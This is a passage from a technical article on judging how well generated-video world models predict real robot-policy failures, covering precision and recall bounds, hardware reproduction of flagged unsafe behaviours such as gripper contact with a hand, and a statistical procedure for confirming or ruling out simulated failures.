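A very poor world model could have i = 50% and h = 30%. It would then predict 48% success for a policy that really succeeds 90% of the time, 40% for one that succeeds half the time, and 32% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. These predictions rank the three policies correctly, so the MMRV is 0, and they fall exactly on a line when plotted against the real rates. If a tester ran the policy from the earlier examples, which fails once in 20 attempts, through the same model 1,000 times, the model would correctly flag 35 of the 50 real failures but would also flag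 475 successes as failures. Only about 7% of its flags would be real failures, barely more than the 5% the tester would get by picking rollouts at random.

Jeon and colleagues found that their correlation rose with the number of trials, as one would expect when random errors average out. More rollouts therefore improve the ranking, but they don't make any single rollout more trustworthy, such as one video of an orange rolling off a table.

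The world model in *SC3-Eval* reached a correlation of 0.93 across the seven policies, but it reproduced the real type of outcome only 56% of the time on average.

In the WMBench benchmark, Ma and colleagues score each generated episode against its own real recording, so a failure the model invents in one scene can't offset a real failure it misses in another. They scored entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition and checked which automatic measures of video quality correlated with the score. World models that kept objects looking the same from frame to frame tended to predict outcomes correctly (a correlation of 0.88). Background stability correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.45), because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. Ratings of physical contact by a vision-language model had little correlation with accuracy (−0.11).

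These figures compare whole world models, so they can help a tester choose a simulator but don't identify the rollouts in which it went wrong. A vision-language model that Ma and colleagues trained on human scores comes closer to doing that. It matched the human score on 87.8% of more than 5,000 generated videos and was off by two points on fewer than 1%. A one-point error can still matter, because scores of 1 and 2 differ in whether the simulated outcome matched the real one.

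## Reproducing individual simulated failures on the robot

The most direct way to check a single flagged rollout is to build the scene and run the robot in it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* did this with props for two unsafe behaviours found in generated video, and both occurred on the real robot.

In one failure, the gripper touched a person's hand while reaching for the red block. In the other, the robot closed the laptop without first moving the scissors. Both failures came from the policy that had performed best in ordinary conditions.

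### What the props confirm

The trials with props confirm the robot's movements. They don't show how badly the gripper would hurt someone or whether the screen would crack, and the team claims only that closing the lid could break it. A real person, unlike a prop hand, might also pull away or reach for the block at the same moment. The team acknowledges that tests with real-world stand-ins are never fully representative.

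Both behaviours depend mostly on where the arm goes, which video models predict better than whether a grasp holds. The laptop behaviour also depends on the model showing the lid move. Ctrl-World almost never showed a laptop closing, so the scissors scene would usually have looked harmless in that model.

An engineer might have predicted the laptop failure without any video, since a policy that is good at closing laptops will probably close this one too. The video is more useful in the scene with the hand, because a gripper can reach a block from several directions and only some of them pass through the hand.

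### The brush and the banana

The generated videos also showed the same policy reaching for the banana when told to move the pink brush. This mistake is harmless with a banana but would be dangerous if the familiar object were a knife.

The hardware evidence for this failure is indirect. All five checkpoints also did badly with new objects on the real robot, so the simulator correctly predicted that these scenes are hard. But people scored each trial only as a success or a failure, and the team doesn't report how often the real gripper reached for the wrong object. The real robot may have reached for the brush and dropped it, a failure that would need different training data to fix.

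Other studies suggest that wrong-object failures in a world model can also occur outside it. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a policy that should use a hammer handles the red block instead, both in the reference simulator and in Ctrl-World. In the paired robot trials in *SC3-Eval*, most real failures to follow an instruction had a generated counterpart of the same kind, but this doesn't show how many generated wrong-object failures also happened on the robot.

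If the Gemini Robotics team kept video of its real trials, it could settle the matter without running the robot again by watching each trial that included a new object and noting what the gripper approached first.

### Why the confirmed cases give no precision

The hand and laptop examples show that a search in generated video can find unsafe behaviour that the real robot also has. To estimate how often such findings are right, one would also need to know how many were wrong. The paper doesn't report that, or how many scenarios the team generated, how many rollouts it flagged as unsafe, how many of those it tried to reproduce, how many trials each one took and whether any attempt failed.

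Two successes would be encouraging if the team made only two attempts, but not if it made thirty. Even with two successes in two attempts, on scenes chosen at random from all the flagged ones, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from 16% to 100%. If the team chose scenes because the videos looked convincing or the props were easy to find, the result might not represent the other flagged scenes.

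Overall failure rates don't show how many simulated failures also occur on the robot. Suppose a policy runs once in each of 100 scenes, both in the world model and on the robot, and fails in 40 scenes in the world model and 20 on the robot. Let x be the number of scenes in which both fail. Precision is x/40 and recall is x/20, but the totals only narrow x to between 0 and 20.

| Scenes in which both fail | Precision | Recall | Scenes with the same outcome |
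|---|---|---|---|
| 20, the maximum | 50% | 100% | 80 |
| 8, the expected number if the two are unrelated | 20% | 40% | 56 |
| 0, the minimum | 0% | 0% | 40 |

The middle row follows from multiplying the rates: if the world model's flags have nothing to do with the robot's failures, about 20% of the 40 flagged scenes will fail on the robot anyway. In every row, the predicted success rate is 60% and the real one is 80%, so a comparison of success rates can't tell a useful simulator from a useless one. In general, with N scenes, F predicted failures and R real ones,

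max(0, F + R − N) ≤ x ≤ min(F, R).

If the tester reproduced two of the 40 flagged failures and published only those, readers would know that x is at least 2 and precision is at least 5%. Readers can't calculate even this weak lower limit for the Veo scenarios, because nobody outside the team knows the number of flags.

Single trials can also make a good simulator look bad. Suppose the policy has a 20% chance of failing in each of the 100 scenes, and the simulator reproduces this chance perfectly. The simulator and the robot would each show about 20 failures, but they would both fail in only about four scenes, since 20% of 20% is 4%. Precision would again be 20%.

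### Later trials on hardware

Google DeepMind has since released newer robot models. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a VLA policy that can control a whole humanoid and a vision-language model that plans tasks and directs the policy. Its safety advances include ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The planning model has also become better at detecting people nearby and stopping the robot when someone comes too close. The announcement refers to a separate safety report but doesn't mention any attempt to reproduce failures from generated video.

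Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini Robotics On-Device mentions red teaming for specific robots, in which the company tracked measures such as collision rates and robustness in unfamiliar conditions. A collision rate measures how often a robot hits things, so it can't be used to tell how many simulated collisions also occurred on the real robot.

The automatic stop affects how a tester should interpret a replication, because it might halt the robot before contact even though the policy is still heading straight for the hand. To check whether the generated video predicted the policy's behavior correctly, a tester has to run the policy without the stop, with a prop in place of the hand. Whether the complete robot is safe needs a separate test. The result also applies only to the checkpoint the team tested in 2025. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced another VLA model in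 November with safety among its improvements, and that model may or may not behave the same way.

Other groups have published larger hardware trials of unsafe behaviour, but they started from conventional simulation rather than generated video. *EnvTrap* (2026) studies scenes in which the arrangement of objects makes an action hazardous. It recreated selected simulated scenes on real robots and tested two policies, OpenVLA and π0, with the same checkpoints and prompt templates as in simulation. Each policy made 60 attempts per condition across three families of tasks. Both caused hazardous outcomes more often in the trap scenes than in matched layouts without the trap, where they almost never did. They also completed ordinary tasks reasonably often, so inability to do the tasks doesn't explain the difference.

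These trials show that a type of failure found in simulation also occurs on hardware. They don't measure a search's precision either, because the group chose scenes that were practical to build and compared rates per condition. But the design is much stronger than a pair of examples, and most of it would work for failures found in generated video.

### Confirming a flagged failure

Suppose a tester has a generated video of the gripper touching the hand beside the red block, and it has passed the screening described earlier. Other groups have used parts of the following procedure on real robots, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

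1. **Write down the predicted failure before the robot moves.** "The policy fails" is too vague. A better prediction is "within eight seconds, the gripper touches the hand while reaching for the block". In one of the examples from Zhang and colleagues, a policy has to stack bowls. It fails in the reference simulator while placing the third bowl, but in the world model A2World it fails while picking up the first. A tester who had predicted only a failure would count this as a confirmation.
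2. **Match the scene, then photograph it.** The tester puts a prop hand and a red block where they are in the generated video's opening frame, with the same lighting, cameras, instruction and checkpoint. An edited opening picture never matches a real table exactly. The tester therefore takes new photographs with the robot's own cameras and generates several new rollouts from them. If the gripper still touches the hand in those videos, the prediction now applies to the scene on the table.
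3. **Repeat the trial.** The tester fixes the number of attempts in advance, so that nobody stops at the first contact or keeps going until one happens, and resets the scene each time.
4. **Run the same scene without the hazard.** Without the hand, the tester records whether the gripper still passes through the space where it was. If it takes the same path, the policy probably ignores hands. If it takes a different path, the hand influences the policy, but not enough to prevent contact.
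5. **Test scenes that the world model showed as safe.** The tester picks some of them at random and gives them the same number of attempts. Without this step, hidden failures stay hidden.

The outcome needs more than two labels. *HazardArena* uses four for its real-robot trials: the policy completes the hazardous action, starts on it but stalls, carries out part of it, or doesn't engage with the task. If the gripper heads for the hand but stops a few centimetres short, a tester who only counted contacts would record a safe trial, whereas the four labels would show that the prediction was nearly right.

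How closely to match the scene depends on the question. In the *WORLDGUIDE* trials, Liu and colleagues kept the lighting and layouts identical and alternated between policies so that a gradual change in the room couldn't favour one of them. A tester can likewise alternate between the scene with the hand and the scene without it. *HazardArena* shifted objects by up to five centimetres and turned them by up to 15 degrees between attempts. Identical scenes are the better test of a single video. Small shifts then show whether the failure depends on a precise position, in which case it may rarely occur in use.

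The more attempts the robot makes without touching the hand, the stronger the evidence that it rarely does so. If the robot touches the hand with probability q in each attempt, the chance of no contact in n attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. A single attempt will miss a behaviour that occurs 30% of the time in 70% of cases, but a series of ten will miss it in only about 3%. The table gives the highest value of q compatible with a series without contact at the 95% level.

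| Attempts without the failure | The real failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

*EnvTrap* made 60 attempts per condition, and *HazardArena* made 100 for each combination of model, training condition and instruction. Making that many attempts for every flagged video would use up most of the time simulation is meant to save. A tester could start with ten attempts and continue only where contact would be serious or the results are mixed, as long as they also fix the rule for continuing in advance.

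The control scene should fit the suspected cause. For the laptop, the tester keeps the same laptop and removes the scissors, and for the brush, the tester removes the banana. If the policy now picks up the brush, the banana was drawing the policy away. If it still can't, the problem is more likely the brush itself or the wording of the instruction.

Estimating both precision and recall requires testing some scenes the world model doesn't flag as well as some it does. Suppose again that the model flags 40 of 100 scenes, but there is only enough robot time to test 40. The tester picks 20 flagged and 20 unflagged scenes at random. The predicted failure occurs in eight of the flagged scenes, and the robot does something unsafe in one of the unflagged scenes. Estimated precision is 8/20, or 40%. At these rates, there would be 16 real failures among all 40 flagged scenes and three among all 60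 unflagged scenes, so estimated recall is 16/19, or 84%.

The recall figure is uncertain because it depends on a single hidden failure in 20 scenes. The 95% interval for the hidden failure rate runs from nearly zero to 25%. A rate of 25% would mean 15 hidden failures and a recall of about 52%. Using all the robot time on flagged scenes would improve the estimate of precision but provide no estimate of recall.

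In the research agenda *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) list among the open problems how to combine large but imperfect offline tests with a small number of real ones in a statistically rigorous way. They also want safety measures to account for severity, since a gripper that touches a hand matters more than one that picks up a banana. A tester could sort the flags by severity and sample more heavily from the serious group, then weight the results so that the oversampling doesn't distort the overall precision.

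The scene must also be harmless without changing what the policy sees. If the real block is shiny, a foam block painted red is not an adequate substitute, because the policy may react to the shine. *HazardArena* reports that its precautions removed the physical danger but preserved the visual and verbal cues that drive the policy. Even so, a policy might treat a rubber hand differently from a living one, and ruling this out completely would require testing with a living hand, which nobody should do.

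### When the failure does not recur

Suppose the robot picks up the red block ten times and never touches the hand. The contact in the generated video may have been a hallucination, but at least three other explanations are possible, and each needs a different check.

| Explanation | Check | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | People label the generated video again without seeing the original label | They see no contact, or can't tell |
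| Scene mismatch | Start new generated rollouts from photographs of the real scene | The contact disappears from the generated videos too |
| Chance | Run more real trials and more generated rollouts from the same photographs | Contact turns out to be occasional in both |
| Hallucination | Give the world model the actions recorded on the robot | The generated video shows contact, but the recording doesn't |

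Checking the judge first makes sense because it takes only a few minutes and doesn't require a robot. Contact is hard to see when the gripper covers the fingers, so people need to be able to leave a video undecided. *RoboGaze* (2026), a system that uses vision-language models to describe faults in generated robot videos, has separate labels for cases where the frames don't show enough to decide. According to the paper, these reports describe the video, not the policy. A clean report therefore doesn't mean that the robot would behave as shown.

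The check for a scene mismatch uses the photographs from the second step of the procedure. If the edited picture showed the prop hand two centimetres closer to the block than it is on the real table, the gripper may have touched the hand in the simulation and may miss it on the real robot. In that case, the world model could be right about both scenes. The tester can move the prop to match the edited picture and try again.

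To check for a hallucination, the tester gives the world model the actions that the robot actually carried out, which rules out the policy as the cause of any mismatch. The model's video should then match the recording. If the gripper touches the hand in the video but stayed clear of it in reality, the model has drawn the arm or the hand in the wrong place.

If the video matches the recording, the policy must have chosen different actions in the original generated rollout. The tester then looks for the point where the two action sequences first differ. If the generated frames just before that point show something that wasn't on the table, such as a second block behind the hand, a hallucination changed the policy's actions after all. If those frames look the same as the real ones, the policy may have sampled a different action at random.

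Chance is the hardest explanation to rule out. If contact occurs in three of ten generated rollouts and one of 30 real ones, the failure is real but the model probably overestimates its frequency. If contact never occurs on the robot, it may be impossible or just rare. A tester would need about 600 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of one in 200 at the 95% confidence level. This matters most for searches like StressDream, which target unlikely outcomes. After ten clean trials, the accurate entry in the test log is "not reproduced in ten trials", with a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.
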